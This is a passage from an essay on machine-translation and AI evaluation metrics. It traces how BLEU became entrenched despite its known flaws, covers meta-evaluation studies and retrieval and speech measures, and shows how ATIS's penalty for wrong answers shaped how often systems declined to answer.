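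Franz Och had also helped to make BLEU part of how systems were trained. Statistical systems at the time gave each possible translation a weighted sum of several scores, such as how likely its words were as a translation and how natural they were as English. In 2003 Och published minimum error rate training, a method that searches for the weights that lead a system to produce the best-scoring translations on a sample of text. The score could be BLEU because a computer can recalculate it as often as the search requires, whereas no group could have asked thirty people to spend a day judging every setting. Och found that a system generally did best on a metric when trained on that metric, so a group that trained for something else risked a lower BLEU score even if its translations were no worse.

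A second series of shared tasks made BLEU even easier to adopt. At a workshop hosted by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL, 2005), the organisers gave entrants the training data, a language model and a decoder, the program that produces the translation. Entrants had to supply only a table of phrase translations, which the organisers judged using BLEU. This series grew into WMT, now the Conference on Machine Translation. Moses, an open-source translation toolkit from 2007, included scripts for calculating BLEU, among them a version of NIST's program, so newcomers could download a translation system and its usual metric together.

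But WMT's organisers soon gave human judgement priority. For the 2008 *Shared Task* they asked each participating group for about eight hours of manual evaluation. The following year, Koehn, Callison-Burch and Schroeder emailed participants their BLEU scores with a reminder that the official metric was people's ranking of sentences. Researchers continued to use BLEU in their papers, and WMT's organisers, like TREC's, had no power to stop them.

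BLEU also spread to tasks it was not designed for. Soon after translation researchers adopted it, Lin and Hovy tested it on summaries in *Automatic Evaluation of Summaries Using N-gram Co-occurrence Statistics*. They found that counting single words agreed surprisingly well with human ratings, but BLEU itself did not always give good results, and they recommended a simpler measure.

### One name for many scores

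BLEU compares words, so its value depends on what counts as a word. Tokenisation, the splitting of text into words and punctuation marks, was inconsistent from the beginning. In slides about its first trial, NIST (2001) noted that its own program and IBM's split "$1,234.56" differently, one treating it as a single word and the other as six. NIST also changed its own rules, taking capitalisation into account from 2004 and no longer joining the parts of a number together from 2005.

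These details received little attention until Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, measured what they were worth. Matt Post, then at Amazon, took the output of one system from WMT 2017 and scored it repeatedly, changing only the way the text was prepared. Two of the twelve translation directions show the pattern:

| Preparation of output and reference | German to English | English to Russian |
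|---|---|---|
| Moses tokeniser | 31.2 | 33.3 |
| Moses tokeniser, with compound words split | 31.7 | 33.3 |
| WMT's official script | 33.0 | 32.0 |

The gap between the highest and lowest score averaged about one point and reached 1.8 for German to English. Ignoring capitals would raise the official German score by another 1.2 points. Post points out that such differences are often larger than the improvements papers report. Readers can't correct for them by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, because the official script gives a higher score than the Moses tokeniser for German and a lower one for Russian.

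Other choices changed scores even more. Adding a second reference raised one English–Finnish score from 22.04 to 25.25. Some older systems replaced every rare word with a placeholder, and a researcher who carelessly did the same to the reference would gain about three points on English to Finnish. Post admits he once altered the reference by mistake, which changed scores by half a point. He couldn't establish exactly how researchers had calculated BLEU in four of seven influential papers, including the one that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

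Tokenisation can change scores much more outside ordinary translation. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) gives the example of a system that writes out signs as labels such as "HAMBURG1*". The output scores 25.6 if the scoring program splits the labels at the punctuation and 10.2 if it leaves them whole. *Code to Comment "Translation"* (2020), on programs that write comments for computer code, describes a case in which tokenisation changes one version of BLEU by more than 15 points and another by nearly 40.

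Post's solution was sacreBLEU, a free program that leaves the user as few choices as possible. It downloads the standard test sets and manages the references itself, so the user doesn't handle them. The user supplies ordinary text, which the program splits by WMT's rules. It then prints a line to copy into the paper, listing the test set, the treatment of capitals, the number of references and the software version. Post modeled it on evalb, a shared scorer for sentence parsing that had settled similar questions in that field and let researchers compare results safely for almost thirty years.

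### Whether the repair prolonged BLEU's life

Post acknowledged that BLEU's "weaknesses abound", but deliberately set aside whether it measures quality well and explained how to report it properly. Calculating a doubtful metric more reliably is still an improvement, though it may also make people less willing to replace the metric.

The coordination example from the theory section shows how a standard program can help keep an old metric in use. When everyone uses the old metric, each group gets 1 from the metric's quality and 3 from being able to compare results, for a total of 4. A group that switches alone gets 2. If inconsistent software destroys two thirds of the value of comparison, the old metric yields only 1 + 1 = 2, and a group loses nothing by switching. A standard program restores the total to 4, so a group that switches alone is again worse off.

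Some evidence is consistent with BLEU having become locked in. *TensorBLEU* (2025) describes sacreBLEU as the "gold standard" for scores in publications and introduces a faster program for calculating BLEU during model training. The background chapter of Stap's doctoral thesis, *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2025), covers two translation metrics, BLEU and a newer one that uses a neural network.

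But BLEU had been dominant for about sixteen years before Post's program existed, even though its scores were often not comparable. Many researchers evidently believed they were, and in the coordination example that belief would have kept them on BLEU just as well as actual comparability. Post's findings could even have weakened BLEU by showing how little some published comparisons meant. The repair removed a good reason to abandon BLEU, but we don't know what researchers would have done without it.

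SacreBLEU also made it easier to move away from BLEU. From the start, users could add an option to the command to calculate chrF, which compares runs of characters instead of words. The lack of a convenient alternative therefore can't explain why some authors reported BLEU alone after 2018.

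## Tests of the metrics and counts of their continued use

Whether BLEU was locked in depends on whether researchers kept reporting it despite having good reason to prefer another metric. Meta-evaluations, which test a metric against human judgement, help show when researchers discovered its faults, and surveys count how many published papers report each metric.

### Early tests of BLEU

The blog post *12 Critical Flaws of BLEU* traces doubts about BLEU to 2003, one year after IBM's paper introduced the metric, when a conference paper reported that BLEU scores agreed well with human judgments only in particular settings.

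Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, made a much fuller case. They started with arithmetic. Wherever two neighbouring words in the output match no pair in any reference, a program can cut the sentence and shuffle the pieces without losing a match. An output of k words with b matching pairs therefore has about

$$(k-b)!$$

orderings with similar scores. One translation from NIST's 2005 evaluation had 18 words, counting punctuation, and 10 matching pairs. That leaves 8 pieces and 40,320 orderings, including one that begins "which will he was, when taken". For some sentences the number was above 10 to the power of 73.

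Real systems don't shuffle their output at random, so this shows only that BLEU could go badly wrong. Callison-Burch and colleagues also reported two cases in which it did.

The first was the Arabic–English part of the same NIST evaluation, where human judges ranked first an entry that was sixth by BLEU score. BLEU scores accounted for 14 percent of the variation in human ratings of adequacy across all seven entries, but 87 percent when that entry was excluded. It was not pure machine translation, because English speakers who knew no Arabic had chosen among machine-made phrases and edited the result. Callison-Burch had written the system's description for NIST, so the critics had some stake in it. The other six entries were all statistical systems trained on the same parallel text, and most had been tuned to raise BLEU.

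For the second case, they ran their own comparison on French between Systran, a commercial system built from hand-written rules, and two statistical systems. One statistical system was trained on 14 to 15 million words per language. The other was trained on a sixty-fourth of that, an amount they chose so that its BLEU score would be slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system, and they rated Systran far higher than its BLEU score implied. This case is more convincing because no person had edited the output.

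Callison-Burch and colleagues still thought BLEU suitable for tracking changes to one system, for comparing systems of the same type, and for tuning "until a better metric has been proposed". So in 2006 even prominent critics of BLEU didn't think they had a better metric for every purpose, and the second condition for lock-in was at most partly met.

Callison-Burch and colleagues also suggested having people re-evaluate some of the projects that had tried to improve translation by working out the senses of ambiguous words or by using grammar, but had failed to raise BLEU scores. They worried that BLEU might have missed real improvements in that work, which a survey of published papers cannot settle.

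### How one bad system can flatter a metric

WMT has tested metrics every year since 2007. From 2014 the organisers judged metrics mainly by Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when the metric's scores and the human ratings lie on a rising straight line. A single unusual system can dominate this figure. Take five invented systems:

| System | Human rating | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73 | 30 |
| B | 72 | 31 |
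| C | 71 | 32 |
| D | 70 | 33 |
| E | 40 | 10 |

The metric ranks the four good systems in the reverse of the correct order, so its correlation for those four is −1. With system E included, the correlation is 0.98.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, looked for this effect in WMT's 2019 data, in which people had rated translations from 0 to 100. They removed systems whose human scores were far from the median and recalculated the correlations. YiSi-1 in the table is a newer metric that compares the meanings of words in the output and the reference. YiSi-2 compares the output directly with the source text.

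| | English–German | English–Kazakh | Gujarati–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems removed | 2 of 22 | 2 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| BLEU | 0.97 → 0.81 | 0.85 → 0.58 | 0.83 → 0.97 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 → 0.92 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.92 → 1.00 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 → −0.01 | 0.34 → 0.69 | −0.57 → 0.82 |

For English–German, BLEU seemed almost as good as YiSi-1 before the outlier systems were removed. YiSi-2 also seemed reasonably good, but its scores contained no information about the other 20 systems. Outliers can also make a metric seem worse than it is, as happened for Gujarati, where most metrics gave a high score to a poor system.

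Mathur and colleagues disputed the suggestion in WMT's report on 2019 that metrics fail for the best systems in particular. That suggestion rested on seven of 18 language pairs, in which the correlation between metric and human scores fell towards zero or below when only the top four systems remained. Mathur and colleagues slid a window of four systems along the whole quality range and found that the correlation varied widely throughout, because four points are too few for a reliable estimate. For German–English, BLEU had an almost perfect positive correlation with human scores on the systems ranked second to fifth and an almost perfect negative one on those ranked first to fourth.

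Researchers rarely need a correlation anyway. They want to know whether their new system is better than the old one, so Mathur and colleagues checked 1,362 pairs of systems:

- When the difference in BLEU was too small to be statistically significant, people still found one system significantly better in half of the pairs.
- When it was significant but less than 3 points, people saw no significant difference in more than half.
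- Between 3 and 5 points, people saw no significant difference in about a quarter.

Most papers at the time reported gains of 1 to 2 points, and gains of that size were real improvements about half the time.

Mathur and colleagues advised researchers to stop using BLEU and switch to chrF, YiSi-1 or ESIM, a trained neural metric. They had reservations about these alternatives, because more than half of the mistakes made by any one metric were shared by all five metrics they compared. Switching would have helped the field, but researchers would still have needed human judges.

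### Pairwise tests and the results of 2025

In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues at Microsoft (2021) tested metrics mainly by pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that a metric ranks in the same order as people do. They used 2.3 million human judgements of sentences from 4,380 systems. COMET, a neural metric trained on human ratings, matched the human ranking for about 83 percent of pairs, and BLEU for about 75 percent. The paper concluded that relying on BLEU alone had held back better models and led to bad deployment decisions.

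This is about as clear as evidence for a better alternative gets. But the result did not hold in WMT's 2025 round. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared 48 automatic scorers on 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for each. They used a softer version of pairwise accuracy, which compares how sure the human ratings and the metric are about each pair. If p is the p-value from a statistical test of whether one system beats the other, then a pair scores

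$$1 - |p_{\text{human}} - p_{\text{metric}}|$$

and the metric's result is the average over all pairs. A metric that is undecided (p = 0.4) where people are nearly certain (p = 0.02) gets 0.62 for that pair. The table gives some of the results for the 14 language pairs that had reference translations.

| Scorer | How it works | All systems | Without systems probably tuned on metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
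| GPT-4.1 | a general language model asked for a rating | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| YiSi-1 | compares word meanings | 0.791 | 0.789 |
| chrF | compares runs of characters | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | compares runs of words | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| COMET-22 | trained on human ratings | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| Sentinel | sees only the source text | 0.509 | 0.495 |

The sentinel metric can't distinguish between translations of the same sentence, so its score of about 0.5 marks the bottom of the useful range. BLEU, which should have been obsolete, beat the 2022 version of COMET by a clear margin.

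The last column gives part of the explanation. Developers of translation systems now train against COMET and its relatives, or use them to choose among candidate translations, and a metric is less reliable for evaluating systems that have been optimised for it. When Lavie and colleagues kept only general-purpose language models and public translation services, which had probably not been optimised this way, COMET-22 caught up with BLEU. BLEU's result hardly changed, since few developers still optimise for it. Their move away from BLEU seems to have restored some of its value as a measure.

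This doesn't explain everything, because COMET was well ahead in 2021 and only tied here. Lavie and colleagues list other differences from earlier years, including fewer, longer and harder texts and a wider range of languages. They also tried ordinary pairwise accuracy and got nearly the same ranking, so the softer formula doesn't explain the change. They call for further analysis.

A newer problem for BLEU is that the reference can be worse than the translations being scored. In three language pairs, including English–Chinese, human judges ranked the professional reference translation around the middle, below several machine translations. Under metrics that count matches with the reference, a system then scores higher for resembling a worse translation. BLEU's agreement with human judges was 0.15 lower in these three pairs than in the five where judges ranked the reference first, while GPT-4.1's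 was only 0.03 lower.

Lavie and colleagues also found that two systems' BLEU scores have to differ by 0.87 points before one can be fairly confident that the difference isn't due to chance. Researchers commonly assume that 0.5 is enough. The gap has to be 3 points for 80 percent confidence that human judges would also see a significant difference. That fits the 2020 results reasonably well, although translation systems had changed almost completely by then.

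The alternatives are also becoming cheaper to run. *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites the findings of WMT's 2026 round, which are subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators".

### Meta-evaluation has scoring conventions too

A metric's rank can depend heavily on the formula used to test it. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) used four formulas to score 26 metrics on single sentences from WMT's 2024 English–German data. One metric came fifth by one formula and nineteenth by another. A sentinel metric that is given only the translation, and so can't measure its accuracy, came sixth by WMT's formula and sixteenth by the one DiIanni and Deutsch propose. BLEU came 22nd or 23rd by all four, so its low rank that year didn't depend on which of them was used. However, the test covered single sentences, for which Papineni and colleagues never recommended BLEU.

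The choice of systems matters as well. In *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, Shayegh and Kazemi (2026) start from the two old components of translation quality, adequacy and fluency, and measure how much the competing systems differ in each:

$$\beta = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_f^2}$$

Here σ² is the variance of adequacy or fluency across systems. Suppose three systems have adequacy penalties of 1, 3 and 5 and fluency penalties of 2, 2.5 and 3. Then β is 0.94, the overall human ranking follows adequacy almost entirely, and a metric that ignores fluency will look excellent. The same metric would look useless on three systems with equal adequacy but different fluency. Shayegh and Kazemi point out that the systems in WMT's data are a small, filtered sample whose balance shifts between years and language pairs.

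The kind of text has a similar effect. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2026) tested translation metrics on chemistry texts, a new domain for the metrics. Agreement between the metrics and people was 0.78 to 0.83, compared with 0.96 among people.

A metric's correlation with human judgement thus depends on the systems and texts tested as well as on the metric itself. Mathur and colleagues cite a review by Ehud Reiter in which BLEU's correlation for German and English changed from year to year between 2006 and 2016, although the formula stayed mostly the same. The correlation was low in most of the years when strong rule-based systems took part. This makes it hard to say when BLEU's inferiority became common knowledge. The best single piece of evidence is probably that other metrics beat it in every round of WMT's test up to 2019, whatever the mix of systems.

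### Tests in retrieval and speech

In text retrieval, the common measures did rather better when tested. Buckley and Voorhees (2000), in *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability*, used TREC data in which several groups had worded the same 50 topics in different ways. If method A scores higher than method B on a measure for most wordings but lower for some, the minority results are presumably errors. By this test, precision over the first 30 documents had about twice the error rate of average precision. Buckley and Voorhees advised anyone using precision over the first ten documents to have many more than 50 queries or to require a very large difference. Researchers who kept using average precision afterwards therefore had a technical reason to do so, which counts against calling it locked in.

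The test measures only consistency, however. A measure can give the same verdict every time and still reward something that users don't care about.

In *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) gathered retrieval results on TREC collections from papers at two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008. Dozens of papers reported improvements, often statistically significant ones, but there was little sign that retrieval had improved over the decade. Most authors had compared their method with a weak baseline, often one below the median of the original TREC systems, and only a handful beat the best automatic TREC run. Scores from different papers were comparable because the collections and software were standard, but authors hadn't compared them. This weakens the case for keeping an old metric for the sake of comparability, since comparability is worth little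 to researchers who don't use it.

Retrieval researchers also disagree about whether they may average their measures. Norbert Fuhr argued in 2017 that reciprocal rank puts results in order, but that the distances between its values are not meaningful. The score falls by half a point when the right document drops from first place to second, and by the same amount when it drops from second place off the end of the list. A system that ranks the right document first for one query and fifth for another has a better mean reciprocal rank than a system that ranks it second both times (0.6 against 0.5), but a worse average position (3 against 2).

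Tetsuya Sakai replied in 2020 that Fuhr's rules were one view among several and that editors should be careful about imposing them on authors. Alistair Moffat (2022) went further and defended the existing measures. In Moffat's view, a measure estimates how useful a list of results is to a user, and averaging is legitimate if half a point is a fair estimate of what the user loses. I expect most people who run searches to side with one or the other depending on the search.

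Wang, Acero and Chelba (2003) tested whether word error rate is a good indicator of how accurately a system understands speech. Their system had to fill slots with facts from what a person said, as in the Message Understanding Conferences. They replaced the recogniser's usual language model, which predicts each word from the two before it, with one trained for the understanding task. Word error rate rose by 46 percent, but slot errors fell by as much as 17 percent. A developer choosing by word error rate would have picked the recogniser that led to more slot errors.

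One experiment with one understanding component can't show how often this happens. Word error rate also remains a sensible measure for dictation, where users want the words themselves.

### What papers went on reporting

Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) made the most direct count for translation in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*. They read 769 papers published between 2010 and 2020 and recorded how each evaluated its systems. BLEU appeared in 98.8 percent of the papers, and 74.3 percent used no other automatic metric, although researchers proposed at least 108 metrics during the same decade that they claimed were better. Over time, researchers relied more on BLEU alone and more often copied scores from earlier papers without checking that they were comparable.

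Researchers' statements from the time agree with the count. Callison-Burch and colleagues complained in 2006 that papers routinely claimed better translation based on BLEU scores without showing any translated sentences. Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) called BLEU the standard metric and noted that WMT supplied only one reference translation, although BLEU was designed to use several. In 2020, Mathur and colleagues still called it the de facto standard.

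For at least 14 years, nearly every paper reported BLEU even though published tests had shown serious faults in it. This is the strongest quantitative evidence for lock-in in any of the three fields. It establishes the first condition, continued use, beyond reasonable doubt. It also makes the second condition likely for many authors, because the tests appeared at the conferences where those authors published.

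The count cannot show whether the main obstacle was other people's behaviour, which is the third condition. An author might report BLEU because reviewers expect it, because it runs in seconds in any language, or without thinking about it, and the table of results would look the same in each case.

The two percentages also support different explanations. Lock-in would explain the near-universal use of BLEU. But an author who trusted another metric more could have reported both, as in the coordination example. Three quarters of papers reported only BLEU, which suggests that many authors didn't much want a better metric. That is closer to habit or indifference than to lock-in. Adding a second metric did take more work before sacreBLEU appeared in 2018, because it often required a second program.

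The count stops in 2020, just before COMET and similar metrics became well known, and evidence on later years is thinner. Lavie and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that they published their table of meaningful score gaps partly to encourage "the transition away from lexical metrics". This implies that the transition was unfinished but doesn't show how many authors had yet to make it.

Counts in other fields are broader but less detailed. Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2020), in *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, drew on 3,867 papers in the Papers with Code database. More than three quarters of the benchmark datasets had results for only one metric, most commonly accuracy. They judged that most of the metrics could give an inadequate picture of performance. They based this on the metrics' known mathematical properties, such as that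 accuracy can look high when one class is much more common than the others. They did not check how often a better metric would have changed a conclusion.

*Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* measures how concentrated language model benchmarks are among the institutions that create them. It gives each of the 248 benchmarks in a public registry a weight that rises with its citations and with the number of developers who have bookmarked its code, then divides that weight among the creators' institutions. It reports that the top three institutions hold about 49 percent of the total weight, with the first alone holding 31 percent.

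These figures may be unreliable. The paper also reports the sum of the squared shares, a standard measure of concentration, as 0.042. A single share of 31 percent would contribute 0.096 on its own, so the two numbers can't both be right. The paper gives its Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to nearly 1, as 0.89 in the text and 0.675 in a later table. It also used a language model to guess each author's affiliation. A few institutions plausibly matter a great deal, but the exact degree is not established. The paper found no statistically significant trend over time.

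More importantly for scoring conventions, it counts benchmarks, not the rules for scoring them. Its most influential benchmarks include MMLU, GSM8K and MATH. Evaluators normally score all three by the share of correct answers, so one could overtake another in influence without any change in the scoring rule.

### Whether rankings survive a bad metric

A good reply to all these complaints is that researchers mostly need to know which system is better, and a faulty measure may still be enough to show this. Moritz Hardt makes this case in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, writing that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did" because the ranking of models tends to carry over from one dataset to another even when the scores don't.

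The best evidence comes from image recognition. Hardt's group built a dataset called ImageNot, which matches ImageNet in size and number of classes but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. People had carefully checked ImageNet's labels, while ImageNot's come from captions near pictures on the web. According to the institute's page on the *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the main models of the ImageNet era, trained from scratch on ImageNot, ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and the relative size of each improvement was also the same.

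A little algebra shows why bad labels can be harmless. Suppose a test has two possible answers, a fraction ε of the reference labels are wrong at random, and a model's true accuracy is a. Its measured accuracy is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon(1-a) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)a$$

which rises with a as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. With 20 percent of labels wrong, models with true accuracies of 90 and 80 percent score 74 and 68. Both numbers are far off, but the order is right. Hardt's group has gone further and proved that, with unreliable annotators, it is better to collect one label for each of many items than several labels for each of a few.

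The argument depends on the errors being the same for every system, and BLEU's are not. BLEU undervalued Systran because Systran chose its words differently from the statistical systems, and more data would not have corrected that. In the understanding experiment, word error rate also undervalued the model trained for the task, because that model made its mistakes in words that mattered less. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic ranking may be similarly biased towards systems that use metrics to select their output, and says that the human ranking will replace it.

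ImageNot changed the data but kept accuracy as the scoring rule, so it also did not test the effect of changing the rule. Changing the rule on the same data can reverse the order of two models, as it did for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA. Those two models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer, whereas an ImageNet classifier always gives a label. Hardt's evidence therefore supports using a crude metric to compare similar systems, as Callison-Burch and colleagues also recommended. It gives much less support to using one to compare systems that differ in the behavior the metric ignores.

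Hardt accepts that rankings are less stable for language models. One reason is that some models have seen more material like the test during training, which can put a worse but better-prepared model ahead. Another is that developers now combine many tests into one ranking. Suppose a table orders models by their average rank on three tests:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
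| Model A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Model B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |

Now two weaker models join. Both do worse than A and B on the first two tests, but on the third they come between B and A:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| Model B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Model C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Model D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

Model B takes the lead, although neither model's answers have changed. Averaging the scores themselves would avoid this reversal, but the result would then depend on how each test's scale compares with the others.

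A biased metric can still be useful if people check a sample of its results. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses a metric to compare two translation systems on a large number of texts, while people rate both systems on a small number. The method uses the ratings to estimate how far off the metric is and correct its comparison on the rest. The result is unbiased however bad the metric is, and a better metric reduces the number of ratings needed. When the unrated texts greatly outnumber the rated ones, the fraction of ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the metric's and people's differences on the same texts. A correlation of 0.6 saves about 36 percent of the ratings, and a correlation of −0.6 saves just as many, because the human ratings show that the metric's differences tend to run opposite to people's.

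## Before and after: penalties for wrong answers that were added or removed

Counts of published papers show only what researchers did under the usual rule. Evaluations that changed how they scored wrong answers partway through are better evidence of what researchers would have done under a different rule. The best documented is DARPA's Air Travel Information System (ATIS) task, which introduced a penalty for wrong answers in late 1990 and dropped it three years later.

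### How ATIS scored answers

In ATIS, people planned trips by asking a computer about flights and fares. Several research sites recorded their questions, and NIST gave each participant in the evaluation the same unseen selection. A system either looked up its answer in a database of airline schedules or returned "No Answer". One version of the test supplied speech, and another supplied transcripts so that speech recognition errors wouldn't affect the results. The figures below are for the transcript version unless the text mentions speech.

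Hirschman, Bates and colleagues describe in *Multi-Site Data Collection and Evaluation in Spoken Language Understanding* how annotators sorted the questions. Class A questions made sense on their own. Class D questions depended on an earlier one, like the question about non-stop flights that the 1990 test had left out. Class X questions had no reference answer, most often because they asked for something outside the database. The November 1992 test had 1,002 questions, 328 of them in Class X. Systems could decline to answer with a special response, but NIST didn't score the Class X questions, where declining was most clearly right.

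Other rules affected how systems behaved. From 1992, a correct answer had to contain everything in a minimal reference answer and nothing beyond a maximal one, which stopped systems from earning credit by printing every detail of a flight. Any response that asked the user a question, such as which day they wanted to travel, automatically counted as wrong.

The organisers of the first test had put off choosing a penalty for wrong answers. In November 1990 the committee that coordinated the programme settled on a formula. Pallett (1991), in *Session 2*, reports that it decided "on 'intuitive grounds'" that a false answer was twice as bad as no answer. With T, F and N for the shares of questions with a true answer, a false answer and no answer,

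$$\text{weighted error} = 2F + N$$

The three shares add up to 1, so

$$1 - \text{weighted error} = (T+F+N) - (2F+N) = T - F$$

This is the net score from the SimpleQA example, 34 years earlier, with its break-even confidence of 50 percent.

### How systems behaved under the penalty

In February 1991 the DARPA contractors' systems had these results on 145 Class A questions:

| | Right | Wrong | No Answer | Weighted error |
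|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU, basic system | 117 | 24 | 4 | 35.9% |
| CMU, with an added module | 117 | 17 | 11 | 31.0% |
| SRI | 109 | 9 | 27 | 31.0% |
| MIT | 82 | 2 | 61 | 44.8% |
| BBN | 85 | 11 | 49 | 49.0% |
| Unisys | 84 | 14 | 47 | 51.7% |

MIT's system left 42 percent of the questions unanswered and got only two wrong. BBN's system answered three more correctly than MIT's but scored worse because it also got nine more wrong.

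The most instructive comparison is between the two CMU systems, one of which had an added module that used knowledge about meaning and context to correct or reject doubtful interpretations. On balance, the module turned seven wrong answers into non-answers and produced no additional right ones, which cut the weighted error by five points. If the rule had counted wrong answers and non-answers equally, each system would have had 28 failures and the module would have seemed useless.

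A penalty for wrong answers doesn't force a good system to be cautious, though. *DARPA February 1992 ATIS Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Dahlgren and colleagues) reports that the leading system, from CMU, answered all but three of 687 questions and got 582 right. A system that is right 85 percent of the time has little reason to decline a question unless it can tell which of its answers are bad. SRI's system left 94 questions unanswered and came second, but it would have come fourth if wrong answers and unanswered questions had counted equally.

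The penalty also had a rather absurd effect in the November 1992 test, where one system scored better when it answered nothing. *Benchmark Tests for the DARPA Spoken Language Program*, by Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, reports that the system, from the Canadian laboratory INRS, answered 317 written questions correctly and 327 wrongly, for a weighted error of 101.5 percent. In the speech version, its incomplete recogniser rejected every sentence, so the system returned "No Answer" 674 times, for a weighted error of 100 percent.

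### What a wrong answer cost the user

The committee had guessed that an error was twice as bad as a non-answer. Hirschman and colleagues mention a later experiment in which researchers tried to measure this with one system. People noticed an error before their next question in 90 percent of cases, and in the other 10 percent they lost several turns before recovering. From these results, the researchers estimated a weight of 1.25 for a wrong answer, compared with 1 for no answer.

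A wrong answer then scores only 0.25 below "No Answer", and the break-even confidence is

$$\frac{0.25}{1+0.25} = 20\%$$

By this estimate, the official rule told systems to stay silent on many questions that they should have tried to answer.

According to the abstract of *The cost of errors in a spoken language system* (Hirschman and Pao, 1993), errors took an average of 1.25 turns to detect in one system, 1.33 in another that misunderstood more sentences, and 1.19 in a system with different feedback to the user. If these averages are used as weights, the break-even confidence ranges from 16 to 25 percent. The right penalty therefore depended partly on the interface, since users lose fewer turns to mistakes that are easier to notice.

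These experiments measured lost time in a laboratory, not the consequences of flying to the wrong city. For answers that people can't easily check, a weight of 2 could well be too low. *Modeling the Cost of Misunderstandings in the CMU Communicator Dialog System* (2001) took the same practical approach with a later dialogue system. It estimated from data how harmful different errors were and used the results to tune the component that decided how much to trust each interpretation.

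### Tuning one system to the rule

SRI's system shows most clearly how the weight affected strategy, because its developers ran several settings on the same questions. The system fitted each question to a template, such as a request for flights with an origin and a destination, and answered only if the proportion of words it could account for passed a threshold. Appelt and Jackson report in *SRI International Results February 1992 ATIS Benchmark Test* that a threshold of about 0.85 had worked best for evaluation. They typically set it at 0.5 when collecting data from real users, because frequent replies of "I don't understand" would make people lose interest.

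After the official entry failed to answer a question, it also left all later ones unanswered until a question clearly started a new topic. Appelt and Jackson called this "a ridiculous way for a system to behave" with a real user, but early tests had suggested that it was the best policy for the evaluation.

They then tried four other settings. "Always answer" dropped the refusal rule but kept the threshold. "Low threshold" kept the refusal rule but accepted almost any template. "Maximum recall" dropped the refusal rule and accepted almost any template. "Maximum precision" answered only when the fit was perfect. The last two columns of the table below apply different weights to the same counts.

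| Setting | Right | Wrong | No Answer | Error, weight 2 | Error, weight 1.25 | Error, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 554 | 72 | 61 | 29.8% | 22.0% | 19.4% |
| Official entry | 533 | 60 | 94 | 31.1% | 24.6% | 22.4% |
| Low threshold | 558 | 90 | 39 | 31.9% | 22.1% | 18.8% |
| Maximum recall | 565 | 98 | 24 | 32.0% | 21.3% | 17.8% |
| Maximum precision | 480 | 38 | 169 | 35.7% | 31.5% | 30.1% |

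Maximum recall is close to what SRI used with real people. It ranks fourth of these five settings under the official weight but first under the other two. It answered 37 more questions than "always answer", adding 11 right answers and 26 wrong ones. About 30 percent of the extra answers were right, which is below a break-even rate of 50 percent but above one of 20 percent.

The refusal rule was a mistake even for the test, since "always answer" had the lowest weighted error. But the differences were small, and Appelt and Jackson warned that the order might change with another set of questions. They were surprised by how little the settings mattered. In the speech version, maximum recall answered 68 more questions than maximum precision, but its weighted error was less than a point lower. Of the extra answers, 37 were right and 31 were wrong, which nearly cancel out when wrong answers have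 a weight of 2.

Appelt and Jackson considered this a good property because they wanted a measure for comparing systems to reflect how much each system understood, regardless of how willing it was to answer. That aim is reasonable but quite different from using a penalty to make systems more careful.

### ARPA drops the penalty

DARPA had been renamed ARPA by the next tests, in late 1993. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues report in *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program* that the agency's program manager had reconsidered the double weight, and that NIST now counted a wrong answer and "No Answer" equally. They don't give the manager's reason or connect the decision to Hirschman and colleagues' lower estimate, which was already known by then.

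The break-even confidence fell from 50 percent to zero. According to NIST, most developers appeared to change their strategies as a result and made little use of "No Answer". The share of questions that each site's system left unanswered shows the change, along with a longer trend:

| | Feb 1991 | Feb 1992 | Nov 1992 | Late 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a wrong answer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
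| BBN | 34% | 13% | 8% | 0% |
| MIT | 42% | 7% | 4% | 0% |
| SRI | 19% | 14% | 7% | 2% |
| CMU | 3% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unisys (Paramax in 1992) | 32% | 37% | 29% | 22% |

The 1991 figures cover only Class A questions, and where a site entered several systems, the table uses its main or best one. Abstention had been falling at BBN, MIT and SRI while the penalty was still in force, presumably because the systems were improving. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore overstate the new rule's effect. But improvement alone doesn't easily explain why MIT's system went from 24 non-answers to none, and BBN's from 54 to one.

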